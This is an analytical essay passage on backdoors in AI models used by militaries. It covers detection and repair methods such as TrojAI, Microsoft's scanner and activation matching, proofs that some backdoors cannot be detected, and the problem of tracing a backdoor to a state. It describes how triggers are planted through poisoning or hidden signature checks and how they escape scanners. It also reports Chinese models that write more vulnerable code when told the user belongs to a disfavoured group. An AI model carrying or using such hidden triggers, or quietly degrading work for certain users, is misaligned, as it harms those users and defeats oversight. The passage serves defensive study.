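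False alarms were a persistent problem, though some of them revealed real weaknesses. Clean models pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit a shortcut much as if someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". One clean image classifier performed very differently on military facilities when the picture was taken between eight and nine in the morning. If a detector flagged such a model, the army would be wrong to conclude that an enemy had planted the weakness.

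Removing backdoors is still an unsolved problem. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it eliminated by the share of the model's ordinary ability it preserved. The best entry for language models scored about 0.52 out of 1.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or a certification body to examine models before they go into critical systems. Since no single safeguard is enough, they would combine scanning with careful choice of data, provenance checks, input filters and continuous monitoring. They also want more research funding, and describe large language models as a "security crisis" because a trigger could be an abstract topic or the course of a conversation. The perfect scores in the language-model round don't rule out this problem, because those models were small by current standards and each trigger and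 response was a fixed string of words.

### Microsoft's scanner and its rivals

Microsoft's scanner for language models, announced in February 2026, also looks mainly for fixed phrases. The method, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model and searches it for phrases that produce the unusual internal patterns and outputs typical of a trigger. It requires no retraining and no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload.

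The scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored with a fixed payload and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. It was less successful on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, recovering a working trigger from most of them. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner also outperformed BAIT, the method that had won TrojAI's language-model rounds, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

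Zero false alarms among 13 clean models doesn't rule out a fairly high error rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that triggers that change with the context would be harder to reconstruct. The scanner needs access to the weights, and it detects backdoors without repairing them.

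Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) question the premise about memorisation in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They looked for memorised poisoned training data in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak signs of it, one related output in 512. They propose a detector that doesn't depend on memorisation. The defender takes a public model presumed clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. The imitation learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts, but it never sees the trigger and so never learns the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for those on which their activity differs most.

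One of their test models produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote obsessively about the Harry Potter books. On triggered prompts, the gap between the two models was about 200 standard deviations above normal. On prompts close to the trigger, it was about four standard deviations above normal, which helps a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order.

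The method did less well on a 2024 imitation of the *Sleeper Agents* models, scoring 0.40 against 0.17 for a random order. That is a useful clue but wouldn't be conclusive on its own. The method also relies on the collection containing a prompt close to the trigger. The team added a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable if the trigger is a popular topic, but less reasonable if it is a code word that an enemy has invented.

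Even a defender who knows the payload may struggle to find the trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, from knowledge of the bad behaviour alone. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a newer approach, in which further training leads a backdoored model to output its own trigger.

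All these methods are for language models. For a vehicle classifier, the TrojAI results are the better guide.

### Screening the data and watching the model at work

An army that labelled its own photographs can check them. Suppose that 500 of its 100,000 photographs carry a false label and experts relabel 1,000 chosen at random. They will find five false labels on average, and the chance of finding none is below 1 per cent. But honest mistakes are common in large datasets, so the army may dismiss the five as errors unless someone notices that all five vehicles have a triangle on the roof. Relabelling also fails to catch poisoned photographs whose labels are correct, a method researchers first demonstrated for images in 2018. In October 2026 Anthropic researchers showed in a test that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

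If the backdoor gets past the screening, the army can still try to detect it while the model is in use. Reese and colleagues describe a method that lays a second picture over the one from the camera. An ordinary vehicle then becomes hard to recognise and the classifier's answers vary, whereas a trigger tends to force the same answer. A TrojAI team built a different filter, which correctly distinguished triggered from normal pictures of traffic signs 90 per cent of the time when it had 300 other pictures for comparison, and 81 per cent of the time with only one. A drone that misjudged one picture in ten would be hard to use, but the filter might help to recheck doubtful targets.

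A model's internal activity is a promising signal for detecting backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a simple statistical probe that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, although it had not been shown the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at Inria, the French computing institute, studied models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when triggered. The team could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but it knew the triggers in advance. Some of the internal features that revealed a trigger also had no control over the behaviour, so detecting a backdoor doesn't necessarily let a defender switch it off.

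Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is a leading laboratory in this field and has full access to its own models, so a defence ministry would probably not do better.

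Monitoring can detect a backdoor only after someone has shown the model its trigger. If the trigger is a triangle painted on tanks, that means after the tanks have arrived. Monitoring would still shorten the time in which the attacker could exploit the backdoor.

### What the undetectability proof covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect, which seems to make defenders' search for backdoors pointless. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems, such as forging a digital signature, are too hard for any realistic computer.

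One of the two main results holds for any model, but only against a defender who can query the model without looking inside. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the model misbehaves only when an input carries a valid one. To find such an input, the defender would have to forge a signature. The other holds even if the defender has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple learning methods, in which a large part of the model consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker secretly chooses those numbers instead of drawing them at random.

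Neither result shows that the backdoors a state would be likely to plant are undetectable. Poisoning a labelling contractor's photographs gives the attacker no control over the random numbers, and an army that runs its own training can generate them itself. A signature requires exact control over the input, which a crew painting a triangle on a dusty tank doesn't have. The proof matters more if an untrustworthy company does the training and the army receives only the finished model. Even then, the army doesn't have to detect a backdoor to remove it. Reese and colleagues credit the work of Goldwasser's team with encouraging TrojAI's later interest in repairing models without first proving tampering.

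Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data, a defender with as many examples marked by the same rule can learn to detect the trigger. Let V be the attacker's rule, with V(x) = 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker marks m examples according to V and trains a model on them, and the model then follows V with few mistakes. The training procedure has therefore learned V from m examples, so a defender with m marked examples of the same kind can run it to get an equally accurate copy of V. If V were too complicated for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker couldn't have planted it by poisoning.

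Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. That small number helps the attacker, but by Kaneko's argument it would also help a defender, who would need no more examples than that to recover the backdoor's rule.

But the defender first needs examples, and in peacetime nobody has shown the model its trigger. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the rule once examples exist, and doesn't cover noticing that there is a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly. It applies best to the first days of a war, when the rival's drones will have filmed a good number of tanks with triangles on them. If the rival realises that something is wrong with those pictures, it can learn the rule quickly, and the attacker's advantage may not last long.

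### What a flagged model is worth

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Of the 5,085 flagged models, fewer than 2 per cent have a backdoor.

If p is the share of models with a backdoor, s the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). In this example, that chance would be about 0.9 per cent for Microsoft's detector for altered weights, lower than for the scanner because the detector has a higher false-alarm rate.

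A second scanner helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The table shows the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor, assuming both scanners have the same error rates.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Flagged by one scanner | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% |

The assumption that scanners make unrelated mistakes is optimistic, because two scanners may both flag the same natural shortcut in a clean model as a backdoor. But TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which suggests that their mistakes differ at least partly.

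The low figures apply to someone who checks every model on a public website. A defence ministry checks a few models that a rival has strong reasons to attack, so it might reasonably start with a higher suspicion. It can also investigate further, because trigger inversion produces a candidate patch or phrase as well as a score. The tester can paste the patch onto a thousand new photographs, and if the classifier labels nearly all of them as buses, it has a serious flaw, whoever caused it.

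A clean scan should reassure the ministry only a little. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a clean scan lowers the chance that the ministry's model has one to about one in 9,500. But if the ministry initially put the chance at one in ten, it is still about 1 per cent after the scan, which may be too high for a model that selects targets.

### A backdoor that has to wait

Defenders gain an advantage over time. An attacker can test a backdoor against every scanner that exists when it is planted, but not against the scanners of three years later. Defenders can use new detection methods on backdoors already in place, while the attacker can't go back and hide those backdoors better.

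Scanners have improved quickly. When TrojAI moved to object detectors, several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model. A team led from Purdue University wrote one that needed a few hundred seconds. The team reported an accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models, compared with 0.61 for adapted older methods. BAIT, from the same group, brought a similar improvement for language models. About two years after BAIT won its TrojAI round, Microsoft's scanner outperformed it.

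Suppose that a rival scans its classifier once a year with the best current method, and that the chance of finding a given backdoor is 10 per cent in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. The chance that the backdoor stays hidden for all three years is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, which would cut the 9 per cent chance of a working backdoor to about 5 per cent. If detection kept improving at the same rate, about 15 per cent of such backdoors would still be hidden after five years. These figures assume a new method each year, because repeating an old scan would mostly give the same result.

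Defenders may not find a backdoor first. Reese and colleagues warn that models are growing faster than defences against tampering, and the published scanners have been used on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. An army that rents a language model may not have the weights and would have to rely on the supplier to scan it. Many ministries may also test a model only once, when they buy it, in which case better scanners would make no difference.

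An army that keeps its old models can also find a backdoor in one after retiring it. A scan in 2030 could reveal that a classifier retired in 2028 had a backdoor triggered by a triangle. The attacker would have lost any military benefit two years earlier, but the rival would now know that someone had tampered with its weapons and would try to find out who did it.

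## Whether it could be traced to a state

An army that finds a yellow-triangle backdoor in a retired classifier has to establish whether somebody planted the behaviour or the model learned it by accident, who planted it if somebody did, and whether a government directed that person or company. Investigators can answer one of these questions and get no further. They might prove that a contractor's employee falsely labelled the photographs, but never learn whether the employee acted for a foreign intelligence service, for a competitor or out of spite.

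How sure the army needs to be depends on what it wants to do. It can drop a supplier on suspicion alone. Accusing another government in public takes more evidence, and retaliating or holding it legally responsible takes more still.

### What investigators would have to work with

When investigators find an intruder in a network, they can usually tell that the intrusion was deliberate. They can also link break-ins through the relays, habits and choice of victims that recur over years, as American agencies did with Volt Typhoon.

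The best evidence inside a model is the trigger and the payload, because the weights hold no login times, internet addresses or foreign tools. Classifiers can pick up odd shortcuts by accident, as the TrojAI evaluators found. But a model that mislabels vehicles with a yellow triangle, and not those with a yellow circle, almost certainly didn't learn to do so by chance. The trigger is also a clue to who would benefit, but it can mislead, because a third country could choose a marking that another army is known to paint on its vehicles.

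Poisoned data can help investigators trace the attacker, if they can find it. A false label is submitted through someone's account, Wikipedia records its edits, and a web page has a host and an owner. But a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find in a language model's training data, and the developer may not have kept all of it. If the attacker altered the weights directly, investigators would look in the access logs of the server that stored them. If the attacker recruited an insider, they would look at bank transfers, travel records and phones.

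Most of the evidence about who planted a backdoor lies outside the model, and it doesn't last. A company that deletes its access logs after a year can't use them to trace a backdoor planted three years ago.

A backdoor is easier to trace once an enemy uses it in war. If the enemy's tanks arrive with yellow triangles on their roofs and the victim's drones ignore them, the victim has a good idea who knew the trigger. Conti's claim that poisoning would be nearly impossible to attribute is therefore most plausible before the fighting starts.

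### No confirmed case

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has planted a backdoor in an AI model. In one of the nearest known cases, a lone researcher planted text in DeepSeek's training data. Another involves Russian propaganda sites, but nobody has shown that they changed a model through training.

The lack of publicly known cases is only weak evidence that no state has tried. A backdoor that works as intended stays hidden until a war, and a government that found one in its own weapons might keep quiet about it. But governments have exposed many secret network intrusions, so some sign of a widespread effort against AI models would probably have come out by now.

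Two Chinese models have attracted the most suspicion, because they write less secure software for some customers than for others.

### DeepSeek-R1 and sensitive subjects

The American security company CrowdStrike (2025) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. The researchers told the model that it was a coding assistant and then added words unrelated to the task, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They tried 121 variations, including one with nothing added, and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250. A second language model graded the code for security, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

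Without any added context, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. That rose to 27.2 per cent when the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

The effect is modest but large enough to worry a customer. Each variation produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 if the baseline also comes from 250. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 100, so among 120 variations, three or four such gaps should appear even if the added words had no effect. The result is more convincing than those odds suggest because the drops in security that CrowdStrike names concern subjects Beijing treats as sensitive.

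Someone at DeepSeek very probably trained the model to react to some names, such as Falun Gong. In CrowdStrike's tests, it refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals came from the model's weights.

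The worse code may not have been deliberate. CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. A model that has learned to treat "Uyghurs" as something negative may do worse work whenever the word appears.

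The flaws would also make poor sabotage. Some of the code in CrowdStrike's Tibetan example was invalid and wouldn't have run, so a developer would have noticed at once. Nearly three quarters of the answers in the Tibet test weren't vulnerable, whereas the best laboratory backdoors produce their payload more than 90 per cent of the time. A careful saboteur might want an effect weak enough to pass for an accident, and CrowdStrike's test can't rule that out, but a backdoor that weak would usually fail.

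### Qwen3-Coder and the American contractor

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American model, and reported the results in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). When the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 per cent. The score rose by 20 and 5 per cent for two other Chinese models, didn't change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and improved by 18 per cent for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

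Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that the firm made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many requests. Spread evenly, that would leave about seven scored answers for each model under each of the 27 customer descriptions, which is little evidence for a figure like 130 per cent.

The appendix also hints at a more ordinary explanation. When given an air-defence task, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against helping with military work in its written reasoning, but complied anyway and produced buggier code than usual. A conflict between refusing and helping might lead a model to write poor code for any country's armed forces.

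In October, Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, ran a test that helps with this problem because it compared an American defence contractor with a Chinese one as the customer. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes the design. Hirundo asked a version of Qwen3-Coder with about 30 billion weights to build a web service in which users store a secret. It changed only the customer, collected 190 apps for each, and used ready-made exploits from an academic benchmark to attack every app that ran.

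Attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those it wrote for a Chinese contractor (about 133 apps against 112), according to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in 40. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were also 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. All these results come from a single kind of app.

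Luria says Hirundo was the first to prove that the weakness is in the weights, though CrowdStrike had also run DeepSeek's raw weights. The weakness's location doesn't show whether it was intentional, because everything a model learns in training, intended or not, ends up in its weights.

Hirundo's repair is more informative. The company changed the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. This fits the idea that the weaker code was a side effect of political training. The result isn't conclusive, because Huang and colleagues found that removing one backdoor from a model usually removed others as well. Hirundo also sells this treatment, so it has an interest in finding a fault and showing that the treatment fixes it.

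### How far such findings should move an investigator

Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Alibaba planted the weakness, and that a gap like this would appear in 80 per cent of models with a planted weakness and 60 per cent of politically trained models without one. Finding the gap should raise the investigator's estimate to (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6), or about 7 per cent. These figures are invented, but any reasonable ones give a similar result as long as the same gap often arises by accident.

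If behaviour like the yellow-triangle backdoor arose by accident in only one model in 1,000, finding it would raise the same 5 per cent suspicion to about 98 per cent. The sharp, reliable backdoors an army would want are therefore the easiest to recognise as deliberate. The weak, messy effects in the Chinese models are much easier to deny, but they would be nearly useless in battle.

### Whether Beijing ordered it

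The evidence on government direction mostly concerns what Beijing could do. *China’s Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese law lets the state compel companies to insert vulnerabilities in their products or leave existing ones in place. But Moonshot is subject to the same laws as Alibaba, and its Kimi model didn't write weaker code for the US government in Booz Allen's test.

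Beijing openly requires AI services in China to follow "core socialist values", and companies train their models accordingly. If CrowdStrike's suggestion is right, this requirement led to worse code for Tibetan banks without any official asking for it. It would then be true but badly misleading to say that the state was behind the weakness, because that would imply officials intended it.

Investigators would need an intercepted message, a document or a witness to show that officials ordered the backdoor to be planted, because testing the model cannot show who gave the order.

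### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can suffer serious consequences long before anyone traces a backdoor to a state. The best example is an American company that was accused over what it might do to its own models.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never given to an American company. *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could "subtly poison the training data" and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

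A lawyer for the US Defense Department told the court in March that Anthropic might manipulate future updates to interfere with military operations, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. *DOD says Anthropic’s red lines make it an unacceptable risk* reports that the department also said it was concerned the company might "attempt to disable its technology" during "warfighting operations".

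Anthropic replied that other contractors run Claude for the Pentagon on closed, classified systems, where Anthropic can't see, change or shut down the model. The government's lawyer conceded at the same hearing that he knew of no evidence that the company could update the model without the Pentagon's consent.

By July, the government's case in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* relied more on what Anthropic might put into a model before delivering it. Parloff (2026) reports that the government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check it but can't check a model that way, and that each update is a new chance to slip something in. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a real saboteur would have agreed to every term and then carried out the sabotage quietly.

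This later argument is technically much stronger, because no buyer can rule out hidden behaviour in a large model, but it applies to every supplier. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models, and found that the government had acted to punish the company for public criticism.

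A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in September, on a parallel designation under a different statute. Anthropic had argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that Congress designed that statute to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the government needn't show a bad motive, because the risk depends on what a supplier does, not why. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and criticises the ruling. One judge dissented, reading the statute as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier without showing that anyone has planted anything or intends to.

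The damage to Anthropic began before either court had ruled, though nobody had found a hidden function in Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled. The Treasury announced that it would stop using Claude, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove it within 180 days.

Fear of sabotage may not have driven these decisions. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept seeking a contract with Anthropic right after the designation and later discussed working with it on a newer model, Mythos, which would be odd if officials suspected the company of sabotage. If Lin is right, officials used the possibility of a hidden backdoor against a company that had angered them. A government could do the same to a foreign rival, which would find the charge just as hard to disprove.

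### Who benefits from deniability

Before a war, deniability protects a state that plants a backdoor. A victim with only the model's weights may be able to show that someone tampered with them, but it will struggle to identify who did it.

Innocent states and companies are also easy to blame, and people tend to state accusations with more certainty as they repeat them. Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and CrowdStrike thought deliberate training to write insecure code was unlikely. Luria nevertheless describes both studies as "early evidence of backdoors". OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that write more vulnerable code for the US government, though it was the one Chinese model that didn't.

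Accusations about hardware have also persisted despite denials. Journalists reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro and the companies named as targets denied it, and nobody has settled the matter publicly. CSIS acknowledges the doubt but still uses the story as a case study, arguing that American firms would be vulnerable even if it were false.

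An accused company can't easily clear itself. Booz Allen recommends banning models that "cannot be proven trustworthy" from government and critical infrastructure, but with present methods nobody can prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour. Publishing the weights helps a little, because outsiders can then search them for backdoors.

A third country that wanted two rivals to quarrel could plant a crude backdoor whose trigger pointed to one of them and let the other find it. The backdoor wouldn't need to work in battle or survive for years, so this would be much easier than the operation Conti proposes.

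Deniability also makes a backdoor ineffective as a warning. Volt Typhoon's access could serve as a warning about Taiwan because American officials were confident about who was behind it. An army that blames a misbehaving classifier on careless labelling won't see a warning, and the state that planted the backdoor can't explain without giving up deniability.

A state that planted backdoors would also have trouble convincing others that accidental flaws were accidents. Once one backdoor came to light, customers would have reason to suspect every later fault in that country's models, and its companies would lose business over flaws nobody had planted. This matters most to countries whose models are widely used abroad. According to Luria, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, so Beijing would be risking a very successful export. The United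 States would be taking a similar risk, since its companies sell the strongest models to foreign governments and businesses.
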